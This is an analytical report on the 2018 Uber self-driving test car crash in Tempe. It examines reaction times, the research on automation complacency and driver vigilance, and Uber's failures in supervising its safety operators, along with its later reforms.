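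The police calculation gave the driver far less time because it started at 143 feet. At the 43.5 mph the police used, a driver at that distance has only about 1.2 seconds to begin braking. The detective calculated that the car would have stopped before reaching Herzberg if the driver reacted in 0.5 seconds, and would have hit her at 12 mph if the driver took 1.25 seconds. He told the grand jury that the crash "should have been easily avoided". The lawyers objected that he had relied on the 0.5-second case, which lies below the published range, even though he testified that he always used the highest value.

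The objection is a good one. The detective took the half-second from Vasquez's eye movements just before the impact, when she looked up to find someone directly in front of the car. That is different from noticing a dim figure in the next lane. By the NTSB's timing, she took about a second to respond. The detective's own slower case hardly supports "easily", although a 12 mph impact is very different from one at 39 mph, and the braking would have given Herzberg about half a second longer to get clear.

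The disagreement is mostly about when an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg. The NTSB's 243 feet is the point at which she entered the area where drivers normally look, but some drivers would have taken a while to pick her out. The 143-foot estimate is more cautious, but it rests on a test with serious flaws. Most attentive drivers would probably have noticed her somewhere between the two distances.

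Vasquez was also supervising the car rather than driving it. Visual Expert criticises the police for ignoring evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform much worse than people who drive ordinary ones. An operator who saw Herzberg would still have had to decide, without help from the tablet, whether the car would avoid her. Waiting one second to find out would have cut the 2.7 seconds to 1.7. Even an operator who watched Herzberg the whole way across could have intervened too late.

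By the time Vasquez looked up, she could no longer have stopped the car before it hit Herzberg. One second before the impact, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and travelling at nearly 43 mph, and it needed about 66 feet to stop. Full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 13 mph, or to about 30 mph if she had taken half a second to react. If the police were right that she looked up only half a second before the impact, even an instant reaction would have reduced the speed only to about 30 mph.

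The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to "avoid the crash or mitigate the impact". That wording fits the evidence better than the detective's "easily". It allows that an attentive operator might still have hit Herzberg, but at a lower speed.

### Herzberg's own part

The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as a contributing factor in the crash. Arizona law forbids pedestrians to cross between neighbouring junctions with traffic lights except at a marked crosswalk, and requires anyone crossing elsewhere to give way to vehicles. The median had four signs prohibiting crossing there, but also a wide, X-shaped area of red brick that looked like a path. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash. Investigators could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median.

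According to the NTSB's analysis, the car and its headlights were visible to the pedestrian from 350 feet away. In the video, she looked over her right shoulder towards the car only about one second before the impact, and she took no evasive action.

Tests on the pedestrian's blood found no alcohol but did find methamphetamine, a stimulant that can severely affect perception and judgement, at 2.126 micrograms per millilitre. The NTSB considered that this level "strongly indicates impairment and chronic misuse". The tests also detected an inactive by-product of cannabis.

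An operator who was watching did not need to know why Herzberg was in the road to brake for her. Investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed that it would brake. The NTSB said only that her behaviour was "possibly" due to drug use, and people who have not taken drugs make all three mistakes too. Her breach of the crossing rules did not release the driver from responsibility, because Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road.

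## Why do people stop watching automation that nearly always works?

Watching the road was most of Vasquez's job, yet she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It added that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. Decades of experiments support that general claim. But most tested people who were trying to do the task, and the police believed that Vasquez was watching a talent contest, so the experiments apply less closely to the Tempe crash.

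### The laboratory evidence

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators seemed to miss signals late in a watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes a test in which people watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. They also took longer to respond.

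Researchers have found this vigilance decrement in many other tasks, but it is modest. Mackworth's volunteers had little to look at except the dial, so his test measured how well people notice signals in front of them. It could not show how often they would turn to something more interesting if they had the chance.

The decline also depends on how much the display shows. In one simulation of air traffic control, 48 men watched a screen for two hours and had to respond to ten signals in each half-hour. Men with four or eight targets on the screen showed no decline. Men with 16 responded more slowly over time, mainly because very late responses became more common. For a safety driver, one very late response can matter more than a good average response time.

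Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) based an argument about design on the vigilance findings. Engineers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Very little happens during this checking, and Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep it up effectively for more than about half an hour. Her point about watching applies fully to Uber's test cars, but her point about the machine being better at the task applies only loosely, since a human driver was probably still better than the software at recognising a pedestrian.

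*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported what it called the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

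After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed consistently were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied. The consistent groups included some whose automation was always mediocre, so the comparison is better evidence about consistency than about high reliability, though it is often taken to mean that people stop checking good automation. For the effect of reliability itself, the NTSB relied on other research, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

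Parasuraman and colleagues also had people do the monitoring task alone. With no steering or fuel to attend to, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built their account of complacency around this kind of result. In their review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone with three tasks, one of which seems to be taking care of itself, shifts attention to the other two. People do this even when they aren't lazy or tired, and it makes sense until the automation fails. Experts do it too, and simple practice does not prevent it.

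This is a problem for the NTSB's explanation. Vasquez's assigned job was close to the condition in which people did well, because she had little to do except watch, but she also had a competing task on a phone. If her lawyers were right that she was reading Slack, which Uber required operators to follow, then the company had divided her attention, and divided attention is the condition in which researchers find complacency. If the police were right, she had added the second task herself.

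However, the good results for monitoring alone may not carry over to the road. Experimenters have to fit enough failures to measure into a half-hour session, but a safety driver may go weeks without a dangerous one. The driver's situation is closer to that of people who have only seen automation work perfectly. Researchers have repeatedly found that such people respond very badly the first time it fails, a pattern they call the first-failure effect.

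Trained people have also missed failures without any entertainment to distract them. The NTSB's evidence for complacency included the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* off Nantucket. The cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after departure, and the navigation system used estimated positions for more than a day. Successive officers of the watch did check the system, but mostly against its own output, and they accepted the estimated positions while the ship drifted about 17 miles off course.

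### Drivers who supervise the car

Steering forces a driver to look where the car is going, because the eyes guide the hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) explains that automatic steering breaks this link. It describes an earlier experiment in which people looked further ahead when the car steered itself, but drove less steadily after taking control to avoid an obstacle. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises similar work on hands-off Level 2 driving, which found that drivers' gaze becomes more scattered and that they look less at the centre of the road or at places where hazards are likely.

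Such changes can occur without misplaced trust, so they could affect a conscientious safety driver whose hands hover over the wheel, as Uber's rules required. But they concern how people scan a road they are still more or less watching, which is different from looking towards the centre console for 26.5 seconds.

Drivers seem to pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and colleagues followed drivers through four-week field trials on limited-access roads. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. When partial automation was on, the odds that a driver was distracted or had both hands off the wheel rose over the weeks, which a laboratory session could not have revealed. The cars had 2017 systems, which monitored drivers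 differently from newer ones, and the drivers were not employed to watch the road. A paid safety driver has more reason to stay attentive, but also spends far more hours in the seat.

Two Tesla crashes before the one in Tempe involved the same kind of supervision. Both cars were using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla drove into a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, the vehicle ahead of a Tesla changed lanes, and the Tesla hit a fire engine standing in the lane. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of each crash. These cases show that the problem was not unique to Uber, and that people in the industry could have known about it before March 2018. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, because the NTSB investigates crashes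 and not the uneventful trips in which drivers were equally inattentive.

#### When drivers look and still do not act

Looking at the road is not always enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a Swedish track in a Volvo XC90, the model that Uber used. The car drove itself almost faultlessly for 30 minutes behind a lead vehicle, mostly at 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the lead vehicle swerved around a stationary balloon car or a filled rubbish bag. The obstacle had been briefly visible on a bend about 14 seconds earlier, but drivers had only about three seconds after the swerve before reaching it.

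The car braked for the obstacle by itself in only the first of three experiments. In the other two, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had tried to prevent this. Some drivers received on-screen reminders when they looked away too much, others had to keep their hands on the wheel, and one group had classroom training with videos about a week earlier on what the car could not handle. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some still hit the obstacle.

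Victor and colleagues attribute this to the drivers' assumption that the car would act. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act themselves. In Tempe, an operator who had seen Herzberg in time would also have had to realise that the car was not going to brake.

The 28% figure is probably not a good estimate for safety drivers, though. All the participants worked for Volvo, none as test drivers or developers of automation, and they may have trusted their employer's car more than outsiders would. They were on a closed track with a backup safety driver on board. A driver may also be willing to run over a rubbish bag, or suspect that the balloon car is part of the test, but most people would react differently to a woman with a bicycle. The study does establish that drivers can be attentive without being ready to intervene, and that instructions do not reliably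 make them ready.

#### A silent failure in city traffic

Nkusi and colleagues provide some of the most recent evidence, and their set-up resembles the Tempe case in several ways. In a driving simulator in Munich, 45 people each completed five 25-minute drives, spaced one or two days apart. The car drove itself along an urban commuting route. Participants had a tablet with quizzes and videos within reach, and a holder for their own phone. Before every drive, the researchers reminded them that they had to supervise the car, but also asked them to behave naturally and make the journey comfortable.

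For 22 of the drivers, the car handled everything until the last drive. For the other 23, the car handed over control five times on each drive, in situations such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, after four seconds' warning. About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the car failed without warning in both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed sign and kept going towards a construction barrier. At 30 km/h, a driver who noticed the failure at the sign had nearly six seconds before reaching the barrier.

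| Response to the silent failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

All this happened even though a camera-based system warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any half-minute. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and that share hardly changed from drive to drive. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, especially in the group without limits, but the researchers did not test this statistically. Participants also reported more trust before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first.

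Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experience of a system's limits keeps drivers more alert. The group that had experienced limits reacted faster to the failure, but the limits may not be the reason. The researchers ran the two groups months apart as separate studies and did not assign people to them at random. The group with limits reported lower trust even before its first drive, so its members may have been warier to begin with. The experiment also had no group that drove by hand, so it cannot show how many of the late reactions were due to automation. Most participants were young men, and they drove in a simulator, where a collision had no real consequences.

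Even with these reservations, three collisions among 45 drivers is a poor result for a hazard that Nkusi and colleagues considered controllable for an attentive driver. Those drivers had only about two hours of experience each when they met the hazard, while Vasquez had much more experience with her system and no camera to warn her when she looked away.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as complacency are everyday labels that sound like causes. An investigator finds that an operator did not watch a display, calls this complacency, and then gives complacency as the reason the operator did not watch. People define complacency with more labels, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of a mechanism that someone could test. Nothing could refute the diagnosis, since every missed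 signal seems to confirm it.

Read literally, the NTSB's explanation is close to circular. The NTSB defines complacency by inadequate monitoring, then presents Vasquez's distraction, which was inadequate monitoring, as an effect of complacency.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that these concepts are useful scientific constructs, which researchers can measure separately from the performance the concepts are supposed to explain. For example, a questionnaire can record trust before anything goes wrong, and an eye tracker can record where a person looks. The concepts also yield predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

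The 1993 experiment illustrates their point. As predicted, consistent automation made people miss more failures, but only when they had other tasks. A concept that explained every missed signal could not have had this limit. Nkusi and colleagues likewise measured trust and glances before the failure, so they did not have to infer complacency from the collisions.

This reply works better for experiments than for accident reports, because a researcher can compare groups that differ only in how the automation behaves. An accident investigator usually has one operator and one crash to study, and already knows the outcome.

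Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki suggested a stricter test in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person watching several things cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals, and a missed signal does not prove complacency. To establish complacency, an investigator has to compare how often the person looked with how often they should have looked. The NTSB cites this paper to support its own definition of complacency but does not mention the test.

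The test can be applied roughly to Tempe. By the earlier estimate, an operator had about 2.7 seconds to begin braking after the road straightened. Someone who needed 1.25 seconds to react, the top of the range police cited, could have looked away for about a second and a half at that point and still begun braking in time. Someone who reacted more slowly would have had less time. A quick glance at the tablet would fit within this limit, but the five-second look before the crash does not, nor do the seven looks of three seconds or more in the last few minutes. Vasquez's monitoring was inadequate by a standard that does not depend on the outcome, though the test does not explain why.

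### How far can this explain a deliberate choice?

The NTSB described the safety driver's 26.5-second look on the first lap as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It also treated her distraction as typical of complacency, but did not explain how a deliberate act can be a typical effect of automation.

The timing rules out some explanations. Vasquez's account began streaming *The Voice* at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered public roads. If she meant to watch it, she decided to before the drive could have worn down her attention. Her longest look down came only about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads. Mackworth's volunteers lost about a tenth of their accuracy over half an hour, and the effect that Parasuraman and colleagues found took about 20 minutes to appear. Neither effect can explain a plan made at the start of the shift, though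 either might have made her slower to notice Herzberg if she had been looking up.

Her experience on previous shifts is a more likely explanation. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. A driver in her position might reasonably conclude that the car could cope, but 73 laps are weak evidence of how it handles rare dangers. The table gives the chance of completing all 73 without a dangerous error, if errors occur at random.

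| Average frequency of dangerous errors | Chance of seeing none in 73 laps |
|---|---|
| Once in 25 laps | 5% |
| Once in 100 laps | 48% |
| Once in 1,000 laps | 93% |

As an illustration, if a self-driving car made one dangerous error in every 1,000 laps of an 11.2-mile loop, it would make one every 11,200 miles. That is far too often for a car with nobody watching, yet most operators with Vasquez's experience would never have seen such an error. The public record does not show how often she had to correct the car. If she corrected it often, trust would be a weaker explanation for why she stopped watching.

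Vasquez may also have learned to rely on the car to alert her. Before their second study, Nkusi and colleagues considered whether drivers who receive warnings at some limits might come to expect one at every limit and stop watching for the rest. Their results suggested the opposite, but their drivers received five warnings in 25 minutes, while Vasquez received only one in her last 19 and a half. She responded to it promptly, as someone listening for alerts instead of watching the road would. But an attentive operator would have responded just as quickly, so her response is weak evidence that she was relying on alerts.

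Trust in the automation can make looking away seem safe, and boredom helps explain why a safety driver would want to. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews (2008) argued that watching for rare events takes constant effort and offers very little reward, which makes a safety driver's job less restful than it may look. A television show offers relief from that effort, and on nearly every lap the driver can watch one without anything going wrong.

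In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (2021), drivers with high trust reported less mental effort than those with low trust and spent more time on videos unrelated to driving. Low-trust drivers looked more often at the parts of the scene that mattered for driving and seemed more nervous. The high-trust drivers' behaviour resembles what police attributed to Vasquez. The study also suggests that unease helps keep a safety driver alert, but it is hard to stay uneasy through dozens of uneventful laps.

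Her glances fit a mixture of choice and habit. In the last few minutes she looked down about once every eight seconds but kept looking back at the road, which someone who had given up supervising altogether would not have done. This pattern resembles the divided attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, as though she was giving the road the share of her attention it had seemed to need on earlier laps. People also often use a phone this way while driving an ordinary car, so the pattern alone cannot show that the automation was to blame.

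Research of this kind predicts what happens across a group. If a company employs 254 people to watch cars that rarely need them, some will stop watching properly, and a few will probably put on a programme. The research cannot show that a particular operator had to do so. An operator can much more easily avoid starting a programme before a drive than avoid a lapse of attention forty minutes into it, and can know that starting one is against the rules. An employer can also foresee that some operators will do it, so Uber's supervision of its operators matters as much as the psychology.

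## How had Uber organised the supervision of its test cars?

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each test car, so an operator who put on a television programme would have done so beside a colleague. On the night of the crash, Vasquez was the only operator in the car. A camera recorded her, but hardly anyone at Uber looked at the footage from its cars.

### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined ATG in June 2017, operators worked in pairs and trained for both roles, which the company called pilot and co-pilot. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, a background report from the same investigation, the pilot watched how the car drove and took over if it did anything unsafe, such as running a red light or straying into another lane. The co-pilot called out road signs, helped with navigation, pointed out odd behaviour by the car, talked to the operations centre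 and logged unusual events on a laptop.

ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. By then she had spent about three months on the road with a second operator, and she went on to spend nearly five months alone.

ATG gave the NTSB two reasons for putting one person in each car instead of two. The new dashboard tablet had made logging simple enough for the driver to do, and the company could run more cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that this doubled the number of miles the same two drivers could cover.

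The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified the logging but said that the remaining operator still had more to do than before, and now had to look away from the road to do some of it. There was also no longer a second person in the car who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to watch.

The extra logging explains little about this crash, because Vasquez did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes. Losing the second person probably mattered more, mainly because few people would stream a talent show through a whole shift next to a colleague whom the company had asked to report rule-breaking. A co-pilot would probably have made less difference in the final seconds. Co-pilots had a laptop to attend to, and one who did see Herzberg would have had to warn the driver and wait for a reaction. The NTSB calculated that the driver had to be braking fully within 1.9 seconds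 of leaving the bend, and the more generous estimate given earlier allows only about 2.7 seconds.

Some employees objected to the change at the time. Fortune (2018), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that Uber went ahead despite their safety concerns. According to Business Insider, one safety driver emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, about it. A former engineer told the same outlet that drivers felt they were "being asked to drive around in circles" while their feedback changed nothing. These are press accounts, not NTSB findings. If the engineer was right, the operators had a reason besides boredom to lose interest, because they thought nobody was using what they noticed.

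### Checking on the operators

ATG's phone policy banned hand-held devices at the wheel. It also banned texting and dialling, even while the car was waiting at a junction. Drivers could use a mounted, hands-free device for official duties such as navigation. NTSB investigators saw posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe saying that phone use was "not allowed in the left seat".

The NTSB criticised ATG for putting the phone rule in a larger policy booklet, so operators never signed for it separately. That is a fair criticism of the paperwork, but it does little to explain what Vasquez did, because ATG had gone through the rule with her in training and she had signed a form promising to follow the booklet.

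The rules for work phones may have been less clear in practice. The safety driver's lawyers said that Uber expected operators to keep up with Slack messages while driving, which seems to conflict with the written policy. After the crash, ATG's own review recommended reinforcing its guidelines on personal devices, for both work and private use. Neither the written policy nor the practice the lawyers described allowed operators to watch television.

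Every test car had a camera facing the driver, so ATG could easily check whether operators followed its rules. ATG told investigators that managers checked the recordings at random, but it could not say how often because it kept records only of checks that found an infraction. It also conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber could not produce logs of when phone checks took place.

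The checks therefore depended largely on operators reporting themselves or their colleagues. After October 2017, operators usually worked alone, so one who used a phone was unlikely to be caught unless she reported herself or a manager happened to pick her video. ATG had removed its best source of reports without checking more videos to compensate, which looks like the most serious flaw in its supervision. The NTSB similarly concluded that removing the second operator had made the effects of poor oversight worse.

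#### What the 18 violations show

Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG looked at videos and identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

At least 18 operators used their phones, but the true number could have been far higher, and the share of operators who did so is unknown. Dividing 18 by the 254 operators in Tempe gives 7%, but the NTSB does not say that all 18 worked there, and the workforce probably changed over those 11 months. ATG kept no count of the checks that found nothing, so the share of operators who failed a check can't be calculated either. Most checks followed a report, so they would have been more likely than random checks to catch an offender, but would have missed those whom nobody had reported.

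The figures also cannot show whether phone use became more common once operators worked alone, because the NTSB does not break them down by date. They do show that ATG knew before the crash that some of its operators used phones at the wheel, and that the rule against it had not stopped them.

ATG's treatment of the 18 was also inconsistent with its own disciplinary scheme. Under the scheme, any physical use of a phone while operating a test car was "critical", the highest of three levels, and the penalty was dismissal. Half of the offenders kept their jobs. Some may have had a good excuse, and the phone policy was less strict than the scheme, as it allowed for discipline "up to and including termination". Still, an operator who knew about these cases could reasonably have thought that being caught once might lead to nothing worse than a training session.

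Vasquez was not among the 18. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had looked at her videos before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had a clean disciplinary record. ATG had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, when she began working alone. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership, not on whether she watched the road, so it is no evidence that she was attentive in those months. The lack of checks also means nobody can say when she started looking away.

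Regularly checking video of the operators would not have taken much work. ATG had 16 supervisors in Tempe, about one for every 16 operators. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video from each of 16 operators every week in less than three hours. Supervisors already debriefed operators for 10 to 15 minutes at the end of every shift. If Vasquez's earlier shifts were anything like her last, when she looked down for a third of the time the car was moving, a ten-minute sample would almost certainly have shown her looking away from the road.

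### Who was in charge of safety

ATG had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. That duty fell to the head of operations, who according to the NTSB had no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for getting the tests done and for judging whether they were safe enough to do.

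ATG had no formal safety plan either. According to the website techyes (2019), Uber replied that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together could count as one, though it accepted that it had nothing formal. No federal rule required a plan. Uber's argument has some merit, because ATG did have rules on hiring, training, driving hours, phones and drugs, but such rules are not much of a plan if nobody is responsible for checking that people follow them.

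ATG's policy was to test operators for drugs before hiring them, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident, following the federal model for commercial drivers. But practice varied from site to site, and ATG had done pre-hire tests only on employees who started in or before May 2017. Vasquez started in June, and ATG never tested her. Her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash and could have asked her to take a test, but did not. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber admitted that it had never carried out any drug checks, whereas the NTSB describes a policy that ATG applied sporadically.

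ATG had no fatigue programme, but it limited driving to ten hours and required a break after at most four and a half. The only fatigue guidance the NTSB could find was a memo ATG sent in February 2018, reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished. Four and a half hours is a very long time to watch for rare events, because attention starts to decline early in a session. A stricter limit would not have prevented this crash, however, because Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening.

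As far as the NTSB could tell, neither drugs nor fatigue contributed to the crash. It discussed them because the way they were handled showed how seriously ATG took its own policies.

#### The four parts of a safety management system

ATG liked the language of aviation. Besides pilots and co-pilots, it had "flight managers", and its shifts had names like Juliet and Foxtrot. It had not adopted the way aviation organises safety, which is known as a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is a formal process, covering a whole organisation and led from the top, for finding risks and checking that the protections against them work. The NTSB used its four parts to sort the failings it had found:

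| Part of an SMS | Purpose | What the NTSB found at ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Lay down methods, processes and responsibilities | No company safety plan; some policies applied only sporadically |
| Safety risk management | Decide where protections are missing or need changing | Too few layers of protection in case the software failed |
| Safety assurance | Keep checking that protections work, and look for new risks | Little oversight of operators, despite cameras in the cars |
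| Safety promotion | Train staff and communicate about safety | Operators did not acknowledge policies individually; supervisors applied some of them inconsistently |

Uber's failure to check regularly on its operators was the failing most directly connected with Vasquez's behaviour. It also made the other failings harder to notice. If Uber had made regular checks, it would have had to ask whether the phone rule was working and whether one person per car was enough.

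Risk management failed to address the combined effect of three decisions. ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, limited its own, and taken the second person out of the car. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left the operator as almost the only protection against a software error. The NTSB considered the removal of the second operator "even more significant" for that reason. Someone responsible for assessing the whole arrangement might have objected to the combination, even if each step seemed acceptable to the people who took it.

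In its probable cause statement, the NTSB attributed the poor risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency to ATG's "inadequate safety culture", meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. This explanation has the same weakness as calling Vasquez complacent, because the NTSB inferred the culture mostly from the missing checks and staff, then used it to explain why they were missing. The specific gaps are better evidence because anyone can verify them. ATG had no safety manager and kept no record of video checks that found no problems, and these facts largely explain why nobody noticed what Vasquez was doing.

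The most direct evidence about values is a list of eight Uber corporate "norms", which the NTSB says guided safety at ATG. They include "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", and none mentions safety. But Uber wrote them for a company that mostly sold taxi rides and delivered meals, so they are weak evidence of how ATG's managers made decisions.

### Pressure and warnings before the crash

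The NTSB's findings cover what ATG had failed to set up. Journalists also made claims about why the company was in a hurry and what its managers had been told. Most of these claims come from leaked documents and unnamed employees, and investigators did not confirm them.

Five days after the crash, the New York Times reported that the project had been falling short of expectations for months. The cars had trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles such as big lorries. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) cited about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Phoenix operation. As of March, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per "intervention" in Arizona. Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California.

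The two companies were driving on different roads and may have counted different events, so the gap between their figures is probably not a fair measure of how much worse Uber's system was. The figure of 13 miles was a target that Uber was having difficulty meeting, so the actual average was presumably shorter. Boing Boing (2018) mistakenly reported the target as the actual average.

At one intervention every 13 miles, Vasquez's 73 laps of the 11.2-mile loop would have involved about 63 interventions. If that loop was typical of Arizona, she had been correcting the car about once a lap. The usual account of complacency, in which people stop watching because they never see a failure, then fits her less well.

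It may still fit in part. Many interventions were probably responses to odd or hesitant driving, not to danger, and ATG's tablet distinguished between the two. An operator who deals with dozens of harmless mistakes might come to believe the car's mistakes are easy to notice and leave plenty of time to react. But that is a guess, because the public record doesn't break down the interventions made by Vasquez or anyone else.

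The same New York Times investigation described pressure from Uber's leadership. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving operation before deciding that Uber's long-term prospects depended on it. According to the passage that Boing Boing quotes, the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show its progress and wanted to give him a ride without any human intervention. ATG had decided to use one-person crews months earlier, and none of the accounts ties that decision to the visit. Preparing for the ride would still have given the team a motive to build up test miles quickly, which one-person crews allowed.

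Two former drivers also suggested to CityLab (2018) that companies had rushed safety drivers into testing before they were ready. This seems to have mattered little in Vasquez's case, since she had completed a three-week course and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

#### Robbie Miller's email

The most specific warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, he sent an 890-word email to the head of the division and to other executives and lawyers. He left Uber the same month. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December after checking it with current and former employees, according to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*.

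He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as saying that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He complained that safety drivers behaved poorly and that some appeared to lack proper training or vetting. He also complained of near misses that Uber had not properly investigated, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. One of his proposed remedies was to put a co-driver back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

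Miller's account implies a much higher rate of damage than the crash records that ATG gave the NTSB. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, while the records list 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, or roughly two a month. Both could be true, because the NTSB's total covers only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may have been counting all damage, including any that happened while a person was driving. If so, his figure reflects more on the operators and how ATG managed them than on the software, which would fit the rest of his complaint.

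The email shows that someone with direct knowledge of the operation had identified the lack of a second person as a danger before anyone was killed, and had told people with the power to act on it. Some coverage went further than the email supports, as in The Drive's headline *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. Five days is a short time to reorganise a testing programme, and silence over that period does not prove that executives had dismissed the email. They could, however, have stopped the cars within a day, as they did after Herzberg's death.

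Uber's leadership eventually admitted fault openly. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation in which insiders described infighting and questionable decisions at ATG. Employees raised the allegations with Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer at a company meeting. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said those words several times, though not in response to any particular allegation.

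### What Uber changed

While its cars were off the road, ATG reviewed itself and paid for an outside review of its safety culture by the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB. The outside reviewers recommended a safety management system, a senior manager for operational safety, and unannounced checks on operators. They also quoted the psychologist James Reason's warning that a safety culture does not emerge ready-made from "the organizational equivalent of a near-death experience" (Los Angeles Times, *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian*, 2018).

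When testing resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, every car again carried two people. Uber had laid off hundreds of its former safety drivers, and it now called the job "mission specialist". The specialist in the driver's seat only had to watch and, if necessary, take over. The one in the passenger seat did the logging and acted as a second observer. New recruits needed at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a car, including sessions on distraction and on how the two specialists should communicate.

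A new camera system tracked the driver's eyes. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This would have made a considerable difference on Mill Avenue, because a report of Vasquez's 26.5-second look away from the road on the first lap would have given a supervisor more than 20 minutes to call her in. Her final look down lasted only about five seconds, so a chime partway through might have come too late.

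ATG also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and adopted a fatigue policy. It began to apply its drug-testing rules consistently. Operators now signed for the phone and disciplinary policies separately, and any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The software and braking changes described earlier took effect at the same time.

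As well as changing its rules, ATG set up a safety department under a newly hired specialist and moved operational safety and training into it, away from the teams that developed and tested the cars. It hired someone from aviation safety to lead the operational safety team and build a safety management system. In May 2019, ATG told the NTSB that the system would take four to five years to build and that it expected to finish by 2024.

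The NTSB thought that these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. But it concluded only that adding a second operator and attention alerts "begins to address" the failures of oversight, and that the SMS plan "begins to address" the failures of risk management. It recommended that ATG finish the SMS. This caution made sense, because the new arrangements had little chance to fail on ATG's short, slow loop in Pittsburgh. Faster roads, more cars and more pressure to add miles would have tested them harder.

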